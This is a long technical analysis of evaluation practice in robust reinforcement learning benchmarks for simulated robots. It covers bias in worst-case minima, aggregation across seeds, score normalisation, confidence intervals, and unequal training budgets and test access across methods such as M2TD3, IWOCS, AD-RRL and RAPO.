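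In October 2024, Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson scored IWOCS on the same parameter ranges. They took the results for the other methods from Tanabe and colleagues' 2022 paper, so those figures are older than RRLS and come from separate training runs. The next table averages the scores over the three-parameter sets of the same five tasks. The units differ somewhat between the columns because each paper rescales scores using its own TD3 and M2TD3 results.

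| Method and score | RRLS | 2022 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization, worst case | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| Domain randomization, mean | 1.68 | 1.19 |
| M2TD3, worst case | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| M2TD3, mean | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| RARL, worst case | 0.33 | −0.01 |
| RARL, mean | −0.30 | −2.59 |

In both columns, domain randomization scores lower than M2TD3 in the worst case but higher on the mean, so the reversal doesn't depend on one set of training runs. In the 2022 runs, domain randomization also had the better worst-case score on HalfCheetah 3 (1.10), but not on HalfCheetah 2 (0.84). The HalfCheetah exception therefore seems to depend on which parameters vary as well as on the robot.

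Individual results are much less stable between the 2022 runs and RRLS. On Ant 3, domain randomization's worst-case score was 0.61 in the 2022 runs and 0.06 in RRLS, while RARL's was −1.28 in the 2022 runs and 0.44 in RRLS. M2TD3 had a lower mean than plain TD3 on Ant 3 and Hopper 3 in the 2022 runs, but a higher mean on every task in RRLS. Zouitine and colleagues conclude from the RRLS results that M2TD3 improves the worst case "while preserving the average score", but the 2022 runs support this only on some tasks.

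IWOCS did well on the mean as well as in the worst case. Over eleven tasks, its mean score averaged 3.01, against 1.21 for domain randomization. Its mean was higher on all nine tasks other than Ant, even though it searches only for worst cases. Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson offer two explanations. On models that the search never picked, IWOCS often falls back on its domain-randomization policy, which is good on average. Its specialists also don't have to compromise between very different models, whereas a single policy does. The switch to SAC may also have helped.

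### Why a measured minimum is too low

Even if every model's estimate $\hat J_k$ is right on average, the lowest estimate is too low on average. In any one test, the lowest estimate is at most the estimate for the model that is truly the worst. Taking expectations gives

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_k \hat J_k\Big] \;\le\; \min_k \mathbb{E}\big[\hat J_k\big] \;=\; \min_k J_k.$$

The gap can be large. Suppose a policy has a true return of 1,000 on all 1,000 models and the returns of single episodes have a standard deviation of 300. With five episodes per model, each estimate has a standard error of $300/\sqrt5 \approx 134$. If the errors are normal, the lowest of 1,000 estimates lies about 3.24 standard errors below the truth on average:

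$$1{,}000 - 3.24 \times 134 \approx 565.$$

The policy does not perform badly on any model, yet the measured worst case is 43 per cent below its true return. Running more episodes or testing on fewer models reduces this error.

| Models | Episodes per model | Expected minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 794 |
| 100 | 5 | 664 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 565 |
| 1,000 | 30 | 822 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 903 |

The first three rows correspond to RRLS's sets with one, two and three parameters, so part of any fall in the worst-case score from a one-parameter set to a three-parameter set may come from the larger number of noisy estimates. In this example, the same policy would have a worst-case score of 822 under Tanabe and colleagues' 30-episode protocol and 565 under the five-episode protocol used in the RRLS experiments.

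Falls can make the error worse than a normal distribution would suggest. The hopper that returns 1,100 in nine episodes out of ten and falls in the tenth, returning 100, also has a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 300. On a few of the 1,000 models, it will fall by chance in three or four of the five test episodes, so the lowest of its 1,000 five-episode averages is expected to be only about 424.

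The error doesn't cancel when a benchmark compares two policies, because it is larger for the less consistent one. Suppose a more consistent policy has a true return of 900 on every model and a standard deviation of 100. Its expected minimum with five episodes is 755, which is higher than the first policy's 565 even though its true return is lower on every model. A tester might still prefer the more consistent policy, but should then report the spread of episode returns as a separate score.

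These examples are extreme because all the models are equally hard. If one model is far worse than the rest, noise rarely changes which estimate is lowest, and the minimum is nearly correct. The error matters most when many models have similar low returns. CVaR has the same bias, but less of it. In the normal example with five episodes, the average of the lowest 100 estimates would be about 765. The mean over all models does not have this bias.

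The remedy is to use separate episodes to choose the worst model and to score it. The tester picks the model with the lowest average in the first batch, discards that average, and runs the policy on the chosen model again. In the normal example, the expected value of the new average is 1,000. A hundred extra episodes on one model would add only 2 per cent to the 5,000 already used.

This procedure can instead overestimate the worst-case return, because the tester may pick the wrong model from the first batch. Suppose 999 models have a true return of 1,000 and one has 700. With five episodes each, the weak model has the lowest average only about one time in six. Otherwise, the tester picks another model, and the second batch gives a score near 1,000. Adding an intermediate round raises the chance of finding the weak model to about five in six. In this round, the tester reruns the 100 models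 with the lowest averages for 50 episodes each and chooses again from the new averages alone. A final batch then provides the score for the chosen model. The extra round roughly doubles the number of episodes.

On average, the ordinary minimum is at or below the true grid minimum, and the score from fresh episodes is at or above it. Publishing both scores would show readers how much of a poor worst-case score could be due to noise.

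### One minimum per seed, or one for the method

With ten training seeds, a researcher has ten policies and can combine their results in two ways. Let $\hat J_{s,k}$ be the average return of the policy from seed $s$ on model $k$, with $S$ seeds. Taking each policy's minimum and then averaging over seeds never gives a higher score than averaging over seeds and then taking the minimum:

$$\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \min_k \hat J_{s,k} \;\le\; \min_k \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \hat J_{s,k}.$$

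Suppose the policy trained with one seed returns 1,000 on a heavy robot and 200 on a light one, and the policy trained with another seed does the reverse. Taking each policy's minimum and then averaging gives 200. Averaging across seeds first gives 600 on each robot, so the minimum is 600, although each policy returns only 200 on one of the robots.

The two scores agree only if the same model is the worst for every seed, and often it isn't. Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson report ten IWOCS runs on HumanoidStandup 2 that ended at six different worst models. Four runs ended at a nearly weightless foot and a torso of medium mass, and the other six ended at a heavier foot and the heaviest torso on the mesh.

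Noise widens the gap between the average of the seeds' minimums and the minimum of the models' averages over seeds. In the normal example with 1,000 equally hard models, each seed's minimum is about 565, so the average over ten seeds is also about 565. Averaging the same 50,000 episodes over seeds first gives each model an estimate based on 50 episodes, and the minimum of those estimates is about 862.

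An engineer who trains one policy and installs it on a robot needs the mean of the per-seed minimums, preferably scored on fresh episodes, because it describes the worst case of a typical policy. The minimum of the seed averages better shows which conditions the method generally handles badly. The RRLS paper says that its worst-case scores are averaged over ten seeds and five episodes for each model, which is consistent with taking the minimum either before or after averaging over seeds.

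## Normalised scores and random variation

Returns differ widely in scale between tasks. In the RRLS results, M2TD3's worst-case return is 71,901 on HumanoidStandup and 274 on Hopper. In a plain average of its returns over the five tasks, HumanoidStandup would account for 91 per cent of the total, and a 1 per cent change there would shift the average more than losing the entire Hopper return. Researchers therefore rescale the returns on each task before averaging them. RRLS and RobustRLlib do this differently, and the choice of method affects both the average and its noise.

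### Two trained methods as the scale

Zouitine and colleagues convert a return $v$ into the score

$$\frac{v - v_{\text{TD3}}}{\lvert v_{\text{M2TD3}} - v_{\text{TD3}} \rvert},$$

where $v_{\text{TD3}}$ and $v_{\text{M2TD3}}$ are the two methods' mean returns on the same task. TD3 always scores 0, and M2TD3 scores 1 if it beats TD3. If it does worse than TD3, it scores −1, because the absolute value ensures that higher returns still get higher scores. This would explain why M2TD3 averaged only 0.20 on the mean score in the 2022 runs. It fell below TD3 on two of the five tasks, and three scores of 1 and two of −1 average 0.20.

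Normalisation magnifies random variation when the two reference methods have similar returns. On HumanoidStandup, their worst-case returns differ by 7,324, and M2TD3's return has a standard deviation of 24,317 across its ten training seeds. Dividing by 7,324 gives a normalised standard deviation of 3.32. On HalfCheetah, where the gap between the reference methods is large relative to the variation across seeds, M2TD3's normalised standard deviation is 0.16.

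A small change in a reference score can also rearrange the whole ranking. On HumanoidStandup, the standard error of M2TD3's mean over ten seeds (the standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{10}$) is 7,690. If another ten seeds had given a mean lower by that amount, which would not be unusual, M2TD3 would be 366 below TD3, and the denominator would shrink from 7,324 to 366.

| Method | HumanoidStandup, published | HumanoidStandup, after the change | Five-task average, published | Five-task average, after the change |
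|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2TD3 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Domain randomization | 0.04 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| RARL | 0.44 | 8.86 | 0.33 | 2.01 |
| TD3 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| NR-MDP | −2.22 | −44.4 | −0.58 | −9.03 |

RARL would move from third place to first although none of its own returns had changed.

Every normalised score also depends on how well the references were trained, even when their returns are far apart. On Hopper, domain randomization's worst-case return of 245 gives a score of 0.86. If better tuning had raised the return of the M2TD3 reference from 274 to 478, the same 245 would give 0.43.

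In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) criticise a similar practice on Procgen, a set of 16 games. Papers often report Procgen scores relative to PPO's, and a few games dominated the resulting averages. Agarwal and colleagues recommend scaling by each game's estimated minimum and maximum scores instead.

### Fixed anchors for each task

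RobustRLlib takes this second approach. Chen and colleagues compute

$$S(\bar R) = 100\,\frac{\bar R - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}},$$

where $\bar R$ is the mean return over the test episodes and the two anchors, $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$, are the same for every method, seed and disturbance on a task. They don't clip the result, so a score can fall below 0 or exceed 100. The lower anchor is usually the return of a random policy, but the upper anchor has several origins.

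| Task | $R_{\min}$ | $R_{\max}$ | Origin of $R_{\max}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | −20.27 | 3,234.3 | D4RL expert |
| HalfCheetah | −280.18 | 12,135 | D4RL expert |
| Walker2d | 1.63 | 4,592.3 | D4RL expert |
| LunarLander | −213.9 | 136.9 | IQL under nominal conditions |
| Open maze, goals reached | 0 | 3.28 | IQL under nominal conditions |
| U-shaped maze, goals reached | 0.23 | 5.5 | physical limit on speed |
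| CarRacing | −30.44 | 900 | threshold for solving the task |
| FetchReach | −8.42 | 0 | highest possible reward |

The meaning of a score of 100 depends on the task. On Hopper, it means matching the expert return from D4RL, a public collection of recorded experience published with reference returns for random and expert policies. On FetchReach, it means a perfect result, and on LunarLander, it means matching the return of IQL, a standard algorithm that learns from recorded experience. The expert returns are approximate references because they come from version 2 of D4RL, and RobustRLlib applies them to version 5 of the robot tasks.

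Because a random policy and a competent one have very different returns, the denominator can't get close to zero as it does in RRLS. Fixed anchors can't change the order of methods within a task, but they determine how much each task counts in an average. Suppose method A's return is 500 higher than method B's on Hopper, worth 15.4 points, and B's is 1,500 higher than A's on HalfCheetah, worth 12.1. If they are otherwise equal, A has the higher average. With an upper anchor of 9,000 for HalfCheetah, B's advantage there would be worth 16.2 points, and B would have the higher average.

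RobustRLlib's normalised scores on LunarLander and the open maze depend on the return of IQL, which is also one of the methods under test. This is a milder form of RRLS's dependence on a trained reference. A LunarLander return of 100 gives 89 points, but would give 76 if IQL had reached 200 instead of 136.9.

Normalising the RRLS worst-case returns with fixed anchors gives information that RRLS's own scale does not show, but the comparison is rough because the task versions may differ.

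| Method | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| M2TD3 | 9 | 19 | 48 |
| Domain randomization | 8 | 20 | 29 |
| TD3 | 3 | −2 | 2 |

In RRLS's units, M2TD3 scores exactly 1 on all three tasks. On the fixed scale, its worst-case performance is almost halfway to expert level on Walker but close to random on Hopper.

### Which RRLS rankings survive the noise

Zouitine and colleagues print a spread after each score. They call it a variance in the text, but write in an appendix that they computed standard deviations over ten independent repetitions. The numbers are consistent with standard deviations. For TD3, domain randomization, M2TD3 and RARL, each normalised worst-case spread equals the raw spread divided by the denominator of the score, whereas a variance would be divided by the square of the denominator. Several of NR-MDP's normalised spreads don't match its raw ones, so the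 calculations here use raw returns.

For two methods with standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ over ten seeds each, the standard error of the gap between their means is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}{10}}.$$

The next table gives M2TD3's worst-case lead in RRLS's normalised units, with the standard error after the ± sign.

| Task | Lead over domain randomization | In standard errors | Lead over TD3 | In standard errors |
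|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.94 ± 0.10 | 9.6 | 1.00 ± 0.14 | 7.4 |
| HalfCheetah | −0.07 ± 0.12 | −0.6 | 1.00 ± 0.05 | 18.6 |
| Hopper | 0.14 ± 0.33 | 0.4 | 1.00 ± 0.21 | 4.7 |
| HumanoidStandup | 0.96 ± 1.67 | 0.6 | 1.00 ± 1.27 | 0.8 |
| Walker | 0.43 ± 0.23 | 1.8 | 1.00 ± 0.20 | 4.9 |

With ten seeds per method, a 95 per cent confidence interval extends about 2.1 to 2.3 standard errors either side of the gap between two methods. M2TD3's lead over domain randomization is therefore clear only on Ant. The Walker results suggest a lead, but there is almost no evidence of one on Hopper or HumanoidStandup. M2TD3 clearly beats TD3 on every task except HumanoidStandup, where Zouitine and colleagues warn that the spreads prevent firm conclusions.

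Domain randomization's lead on the mean score is more reliable. It is 17.5 standard errors on Ant, 12.6 on HalfCheetah and 4.6 on Hopper, but only 1.0 on Walker and 0.2 on HumanoidStandup.

Averaged over the five tasks, M2TD3 leads domain randomization by 0.48 in the worst case, but this is only 1.4 standard errors if the tasks' errors are independent. HumanoidStandup contributes 94 per cent of the squared error because its two reference scores are so close, and normalising divides by the difference between them. Without that task, the lead would be smaller, at 0.36, but equal to 3.3 standard errors. A tester shouldn't drop a task after seeing the results, but a scale with a stable denominator would have kept HumanoidStandup from dominating the error.

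### Why more episodes don't replace more seeds

Measured returns vary between trained agents because the agents start with different random network weights and then learn from different experience. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) compares these two sources of variation to nature and nurture. Each trained policy's return also varies from one test episode to the next, partly because the starting position changes.

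Let $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ be the standard deviation of true performance between seeds and $\sigma_{\text{ep}}$ the standard deviation between episodes of one policy. With $S$ seeds and $n$ episodes per seed, the standard error of the mean on one model is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2}{S} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{ep}}^2}{S\,n}}.$$

Running more episodes per seed reduces only the part of the standard error that comes from variation between episodes. If the standard deviation is 500 between seeds and 300 between episodes, five seeds with 20 episodes each give a standard error of 226. Raising the number of episodes to 2,000 per seed lowers it only to 224. Twenty seeds with five episodes each give 116 with the same total of 100 episodes, although training the 15 extra policies takes far more compute than testing them.

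Testing on more models doesn't make up for having few seeds. An RRLS three-parameter test of one method runs 50,000 episodes, but they come from only ten policies, one per seed. Dividing the spread between seeds by $\sqrt{50{,}000}$ instead of $\sqrt{10}$ would make the standard error about 71 times too small. The models add no random error to a comparison on a fixed grid, because every policy is tested on the same ones. Extra episodes reduce the downward bias of a measured minimum, so they are still useful for worst-case scores.

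Experiments with only a few seeds can also miss rare training failures. Patterson and colleagues trained DQN, a standard algorithm, on a small navigation task, and about 5 per cent of runs turned out very badly. A sample of ten runs had a 60 per cent chance of including none of these. In one set of ten good runs, four of the confidence intervals they tried missed the true mean. About 20 runs were enough for accurate bootstrap intervals, and 30 for an accurate mean.

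The table applies this failure rate to the number of seeds used in each of the three suites. It also gives the half-width of a 95 per cent confidence interval for the mean, calculated with Student's t-distribution to account for the uncertainty in a standard deviation estimated from few runs.

| Seeds | Suite | Half-width, in standard deviations | Chance of missing a 5% failure |
|---|---|---|---|
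| 3 | Robust-Gymnasium, single-agent tasks | 2.48 | 86% |
| 5 | RobustRLlib | 1.24 | 77% |
| 10 | RRLS | 0.72 | 60% |
| 30 | none | 0.37 | 21% |

The t interval assumes that performance is roughly normal across seeds, which isn't always plausible. TD3's worst-case return on Walker has a mean of 114 and a standard deviation of 211. Since such returns rarely go far below zero, one or two seeds probably did much better than the rest.

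### Paired episodes and bootstrap intervals

Chen and colleagues test every policy for 20 episodes per condition with the same evaluation seed, so that different methods start from the same random positions. If a difficult start hurts both policies, part of its effect cancels when the tester subtracts their returns. If each policy's returns have a standard deviation of 300 across episodes, the standard error of the difference in mean return is 95 with 20 unpaired episodes per policy. With paired episodes and a correlation of 0.8, it falls to 42. The benefit is smaller if the two robots soon move differently, and pairing doesn't remove variation between training seeds.

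The word "paired" has another meaning in RobustRLlib, where a "paired gain" is a method's improvement over its own base learner. The method's training runs are independent of the base learner's.

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty without assuming a normal distribution. The tester randomly draws as many results as there are seeds, with replacement, then recalculates the score, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95 per cent of the recalculated scores form the confidence interval. Patterson and colleagues recommend the bootstrap by default, and a Student's t interval where the distribution of results supports it.

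For scores averaged over several tasks, Agarwal and colleagues recommend stratified bootstrap confidence intervals, which resample the runs separately within each task. They checked the method on 26 Atari games by drawing small sets of runs from a large pool. The intervals were reliable with ten runs per game but too narrow with three.

Chen and colleagues follow this approach with 10,000 resamples for groups of related methods. They resample whole training seeds and use the same draw for every condition of a task. A policy that is weak under high gravity may also be weak under low gravity, so resampling each condition separately, which treats these errors as independent, could make the interval too narrow.

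Five seeds are still few for this procedure. The bootstrap variance of a mean over $n$ seeds is, on average, too small by a factor of $(n-1)/n$, so with five seeds the intervals are about 11 per cent too narrow, even when the average covers many tasks. Correcting this would matter most for gains whose intervals only just exclude zero.

### Current advice and the three suites

Both guides recommend reporting uncertainty as well as averages, but they differ on the interquartile mean, which drops the highest and lowest quarters of the results. Agarwal and colleagues prefer it because a few extreme results have less influence on it. Patterson and colleagues find it most useful across tasks, some of which may be trivial and others impossible. They warn that it can hide catastrophic failures when used across seeds. This is a serious drawback for a robustness benchmark, which should detect a policy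 that fails on one seed in ten.

Agarwal and colleagues also suggest reporting the probability that one method beats another on a randomly chosen task. This needs no normalisation, because it compares returns only within a task. If the RRLS worst-case scores are normally distributed across seeds, the probability that a single M2TD3 policy beats a single domain-randomization policy is 55 per cent on Hopper, 72 per cent on Walker and more than 99 per cent on Ant. The average over all five tasks is about 65 per cent. For someone who can train only one policy, this is more informative than a normalised lead of 0.48.

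RRLS uses the most seeds of the three suites and publishes raw returns with standard deviations, so readers can check its rankings. But Zouitine and colleagues don't give confidence intervals for the gaps between methods, and their tables omit the per-seed results needed to bootstrap them. The spread they print beside each five-task average is the mean of the five tasks' standard deviations, not the standard deviation of the average. Robust-Gymnasium uses three seeds, enough to establish only very large differences. RobustRLlib follows the advice of Agarwal and colleagues most closely, with mostly fixed external anchors and stratified intervals, but it uses half as many seeds as RRLS.

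## Unequal training conditions between methods

With enough seeds, a benchmark can show that one method's policies score higher than another's, but not why. The higher-scoring method may have trained on the masses used in the test, had a better implementation or used a hundred times as much computation. Any of these can raise a score as much as the adversary or risk measure that a paper studies. Before attributing a higher score to the robust method itself, a reader needs to check whether the methods differed in access to models, overlap between training and test, information, budget, base learner or tuning.

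### Access to other models

Zouitine and colleagues divide practical robust methods into those that interact only with the nominal model and those that can sample from the whole uncertainty set. RRLS implements only the second kind. The researchers justify this choice by saying that nominal-only methods have a firmer mathematical basis but perform worse because they can't learn from altered dynamics. They add that the theory generally hasn't led to algorithms that scale to complex tasks.

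A method with a single simulator can still guard against other dynamics by giving extra weight to the bad outcomes that the nominal model sometimes produces. Kim and Sreenath use a standard identity for this. Let $\hat p$ be the nominal distribution over next states and $V$ the value of each next state. Let $\epsilon$ limit the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. Then

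$$\inf_{p:\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,\hat p)\le\epsilon}\mathbb{E}_p[V] \;=\; \sup_{\eta>0}\left\{-\frac{1}{\eta}\log\mathbb{E}_{\hat p}\big[e^{-\eta V}\big]-\frac{\epsilon}{\eta}\right\}.$$

The left side is the expected value under the worst distribution within the limit. The right side can be estimated using only samples from the nominal model, and $\eta$ controls how much extra weight the low values get. Suppose a hopper lands safely nine times in ten, with a value of 100, and otherwise falls, with a value of 0. The ordinary expected value is 90. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the worst distribution allowed raises the chance of a fall to about 26 per cent, so the robust value is about 74.

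If the nominal hopper never falls, however, no reweighting can make it fall. In a deterministic simulator such as MuJoCo, each state and action leads to exactly one next state. Every other next-state distribution then has infinite divergence from the nominal one, so the robust value equals the ordinary one. This is probably one reason the theory has had little effect on these tasks.

Kim and Sreenath's method, RAPO, uses an ensemble of simulators with different parameters. They write that the policies train under nominal dynamics, and RAPO does collect its episodes under them. But it draws the next states for its value estimates from the ensemble, so it has access to more dynamics than a method that trains only on the nominal simulator.

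Because RRLS leaves out nominal-only methods, it can't test the claim that they perform worse or show engineers how much return they would gain by building an adjustable simulator. There is some evidence against the claim. AD-RRL, the diffusion method, trains with fixed physics, and Foffano and colleagues report that it outperformed both domain randomization and M2TD3 when the physics changed. SAC trained only on the nominal model also beat M2TD3's worst case on Hopper 2.

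RRLS doesn't follow its own selection rule strictly either, since NR-MDP never samples from the sets of masses and frictions.

### Practising on the test

Domain randomization and M2TD3 train on the same parameter ranges that RRLS uses for testing, while TD3 and NR-MDP are tested on altered masses without having trained on them. TD3 and NR-MDP had the two lowest worst-case scores on all five tasks, although TD3 was barely behind domain randomization on HumanoidStandup. Part of the ranking may only reflect which methods were trained on altered masses.

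RARL's adversary probably also chose masses and frictions rather than forces. The paper suggests reproducing RARL with a wrapper that changes such parameters, but it never states outright which kind of adversary the experiments used. The appendix lists settings for TD3 and M2TD3 but none for RARL's adversary. One sentence in the text attributes the mass and friction ranges to RARL and the force ranges to M2TD3, while the table captions do the reverse.

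If the adversary chose masses, RARL's poor averages are evidence against training with an adversary that can change the robot's masses at every step, which is a different method from the one Pinto and colleagues published. If it applied forces, the scores measure how well training against those forces transfers to changed masses.

Foffano and colleagues write that all agents trained with the default physics, but their appendix lists training ranges for domain randomization. For Hopper, these are 0.5 to 6.5 for mass and 0.1 to 3.0 for friction. None of the ranges includes gravity, although the tests on Hopper, HalfCheetah and InvertedPendulum change it. The domain randomization agents had therefore trained on one kind of change in these tests but not on changes in gravity, while the AD-RRL agents had trained on neither.

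Here the mismatch favours the baseline. If AD-RRL scores higher even on masses that domain randomization trained on, unequal access can't explain the lead.

M2TD3 may have had the opposite problem. Foffano and colleagues ran the original code and wrote a new configuration only for Reacher, so the other tasks presumably kept the ranges that came with the code. In the two- and three-parameter Hopper sets from the M2TD3 paper, the torso is always lighter than the nominal one. An agent trained on those sets would never have trained on the nominal hopper, which might help explain why M2TD3's return on it was 362, against 2,999 for PPO. The one-parameter set changes only friction, though, and M2TD3 also did poorly on that set in the M2TD3 paper.

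### What the critic and the policy can see

M2TD3's critic receives the masses and frictions during training, whereas the usual critic for domain randomization receives only the state and action. Suppose an action leads to a return of 1,000 with a light torso and 200 with a heavy one, and training uses both equally often. A critic that doesn't receive the mass learns the average, 600, for both, while M2TD3's critic can learn the two values separately.

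Zouitine and colleagues write that all their baselines share one architecture, with a critic that takes the state and action. But they also run M2TD3 from its authors' code and describe its critic as $Q(s,a,p)$, which also takes the environment's parameters $p$. Part of M2TD3's worst-case lead may come from this extra input. A fair control would also give $p$ to the critic for domain randomization. This would require nothing extra at test time, because only the policy runs on the robot.

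A policy's inputs must also be available on the real robot. The oracle agents in *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* would need a way to measure the true parameters, while the stacked agents need only the previous state and action, which any robot can store.

IWOCS also gets indirect information about the physics at test time, because its specialists' prediction errors depend on how the robot actually moved. M2TD3's policy takes only the current state as input, so IWOCS's advantage over it may come partly from this extra information.

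### What counts as training

Kim and Sreenath matched the number of training episodes and the network sizes across methods. However, RAPO also simulates next states in its ensemble at each step of an episode. With 16 simulators and 16 samples, the settings around which the paper tests sensitivity, this can add 16 simulated steps for each step in the matched budget. RAPO also needs a simulator that can start from any given state, because it compares all the models from the same states.

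The additional simulation seems to help. On Ant, increasing the number of simulators from four to sixteen raised the normalised return from 0.50 (standard deviation 0.06) to 0.62 (0.03) over five seeds. Kim and Sreenath acknowledge that RAPO needs more computation per step. PPO with domain randomization might also have improved with 17 times as many simulated steps, which a comparison at equal numbers of episodes can't rule out.

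The gap in computation is much wider for AD-RRL. Every method in the AD-RRL paper's main experiments took 1.5 million steps in the environment, but AD-RRL trains its policy on episodes generated by a diffusion model, which don't count towards that total.

| Method | Training time per task | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| AD-RRL | 3 days 20 hours | cluster node with an A100 graphics card |
| PolyGRAD | 2 days 14 hours | cluster node with an A100 graphics card |
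| M2TD3 | 2 to 3.5 hours | laptop |
| PPO, with or without domain randomization | 30 minutes | laptop |

AD-RRL took 184 times as long as PPO, even though it ran on a far more powerful machine. A researcher could have tried more than a hundred PPO settings in the time of one AD-RRL run.

Foffano and colleagues partly address this by giving the faster methods 3 million steps. AD-RRL remained level or ahead on average, but M2TD3 overtook it on Walker under changed physics. Some baselines got worse with more training, including domain randomization on Walker and Hopper. The researchers attribute this to overfitting to the nominal environment, but that is an odd explanation for domain randomization, which trains on many environments. With five runs per method, the decline could also be partly noise.

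In methods with an adversary, the adversary needs experience too. If the agent and the adversary take equal turns and each learns only during its own, the agent gets 2.5 million steps of a 5-million-step budget. Zouitine and colleagues scored all methods after 5 million steps to compare them after convergence. On Walker, however, TD3 and domain randomization learned quickly at the start, while RARL stabilised only towards the end. An earlier cut-off would have favoured domain randomization, and a later one might have helped RARL.

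IWOCS divides its training into repeated runs, one for each new worst model. Its gain over other methods could come from searching for the worst case or just from having several specialists. Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson point out that their basic convergence argument still holds if the algorithm picks each new model at random. A useful control would therefore be to train the same number of specialists, with the same number of steps for each, on random models instead of the worst ones. If IWOCS scored higher than this control, that would be good evidence that the search itself helps.

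### Base learners and their code

All five methods in the RRLS experiments use TD3, with the same layer sizes, learning rate and discount factor. However, the M2TD3 code comes from its authors and learns from 100 stored transitions per update, while the plain TD3 code comes from the CleanRL library and uses 256. If both update once per step, M2TD3 processes about 500 million transitions over a full run and TD3 about 1.28 billion. This difference may well hold M2TD3 back, but the direction of the effect is uncertain without a test. Setting every range in the M2TD3 code to the nominal value would make the method close to plain TD3, and a tester could then compare its results with those of CleanRL's version.

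A well-tuned implementation can also make an ordinary method look robust. Foffano and colleagues attribute the surprisingly small drop in PPO's and TRPO's returns in their tests to the well-tuned versions in the Stable-Baselines3 library. On the nominal Hopper, TRPO returned 3,270, almost the same as AD-RRL's 3,280. CPPO, which adds a CVaR constraint to PPO but comes from separate code, returned 2,596, about 400 less than PPO. This gap can't be confidently attributed to the constraint, because the implementations also differ and the standard errors are about 300 and 430.

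AD-RRL's comparison with PolyGRAD is better evidence for adversarial steering than its much larger lead over M2TD3, because AD-RRL extends PolyGRAD's code. The main differences are the steering towards low-return episodes and the network that predicts their returns. On nominal Walker, AD-RRL returned 4,358 and PolyGRAD 3,489, a gap of about 1.8 standard errors. PolyGRAD was slightly ahead on nominal Hopper, but its return fell more when the physics changed.

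Removing one part of a method is another way to keep the code constant, but the replacement can introduce a new difference. Without its adversarial network, RAPO must solve for $\eta$ numerically. Kim and Sreenath limit the number of iterations to save time and write that this makes the calculation less effective. The full method's lead over this version therefore reflects both the benefit of the network and the unfinished calculation.

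### Tuning on the test models

Part of a policy's score may come from tuning on the test models, even if the policy never trained on them. This happens when a researcher tries several learning rates and keeps the one with the best return on the test grid.

RRLS takes its M2TD3 settings from code written for the paper that introduced the parameter ranges RRLS uses. If Tanabe and colleagues chose those settings by their results on these ranges, M2TD3 had an advantage over baselines that used default settings. IWOCS is also partly tuned on the range used to score it, because it searches that range with each candidate value of its prediction-error threshold.

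The choice of checkpoint (the saved version of the policy that is tested) can matter as much. In the run with 3 million steps, M2TD3's return on InvertedPendulum dropped substantially late in training, so testing the final policy would give a lower score than testing the best earlier checkpoint.

Keeping the best checkpoint is reasonable if the researcher chooses it on models that aren't used in the test. Choosing it on the test itself inflates the score even when all the checkpoints are equally good. If 20 checkpoints each have a true return of 1,000, and the tester runs each for 20 episodes whose returns have a standard deviation of 300, the highest of the 20 averages will be about 1,125. Running the chosen checkpoint again on new episodes removes this inflation, but the selection still favors policies that happen to suit the masses used in the test.

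### Four recent protocols

The next table sets two papers on individual methods from 2025 and 2026 beside two from 2024 that share a set of parameter ranges.

| | RRLS, Zouitine and colleagues | IWOCS, Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson | AD-RRL, Foffano and colleagues | RAPO, Kim and Sreenath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2024 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
| Tasks | five MuJoCo robots | eleven sets on MuJoCo robots | five MuJoCo tasks | four walking robots and a drone |
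| Changes (walking robots for RAPO) | three masses or frictions together | two or three together | mass, friction, gravity or motor strength | mass, inertia, friction or torque, one at a time |
| Test range | ranges from the M2TD3 paper | same ranges | separate for each task, in plots | 0.5 to 1.5 times nominal |
| Score | grid minimum and mean | grid minimum and mean | mean return at each setting | mean return at each setting |
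| Seeds | 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Robust baselines | domain randomization, M2TD3, RARL, NR-MDP | domain randomization, M2TD3, RARL, from 2022 runs | domain randomization, M2TD3, CPPO | domain randomization, RARL, EPOpt |
| Budget | 5 million steps | 4 or 5 million steps, plus searches | 1.5 million steps | equal episodes, more computation for RAPO |

No two of these papers allow a direct comparison of their main methods. RRLS and IWOCS come closest because they use the same ranges and two scores, but IWOCS uses SAC and its baseline figures come from older runs.

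The AD-RRL and RAPO papers both test Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker, change mass and friction, and include PPO with domain randomization, but their versions of that baseline differ a great deal. Foffano and colleagues drew Hopper's mass from 0.14 to 1.84 times the nominal torso mass, while Kim and Sreenath treat 0.8 to 1.2 times nominal as the training range. A method could therefore beat one version of domain randomization and lose to the other.

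The simulators may differ too. Kim and Sreenath cite Brax, a different physics engine from MuJoCo, for the Walker task. They also report that raising friction above its nominal value did not change the force on the robot, so five of their eleven friction settings repeat the nominal test. Other recent papers, such as *UACER*, score policies against a newly trained adversary, which makes comparison even harder.

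### When equal conditions are unfair

Some researchers would object to equalising training conditions because the methods are designed for different situations. A nominal-only method is for someone who has one simulator or a single real robot. If a benchmark lets other methods train on every mass in the test and ranks them all together, the nominal-only method will look weak at something it wasn't designed to do. Restricting M2TD3 to the nominal model would be just as pointless, since its adversary would have no other models to choose from.

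Equal budgets have the same difficulty. If AD-RRL had to finish in PPO's half hour, it would complete about 8,000 environment steps at its current speed, or roughly eight full episodes. Equal steps make sense on a real robot, where steps are harder to obtain than computing time. In a fast simulator, an engineer cares more about training time and would probably choose a method that takes 30 minutes.

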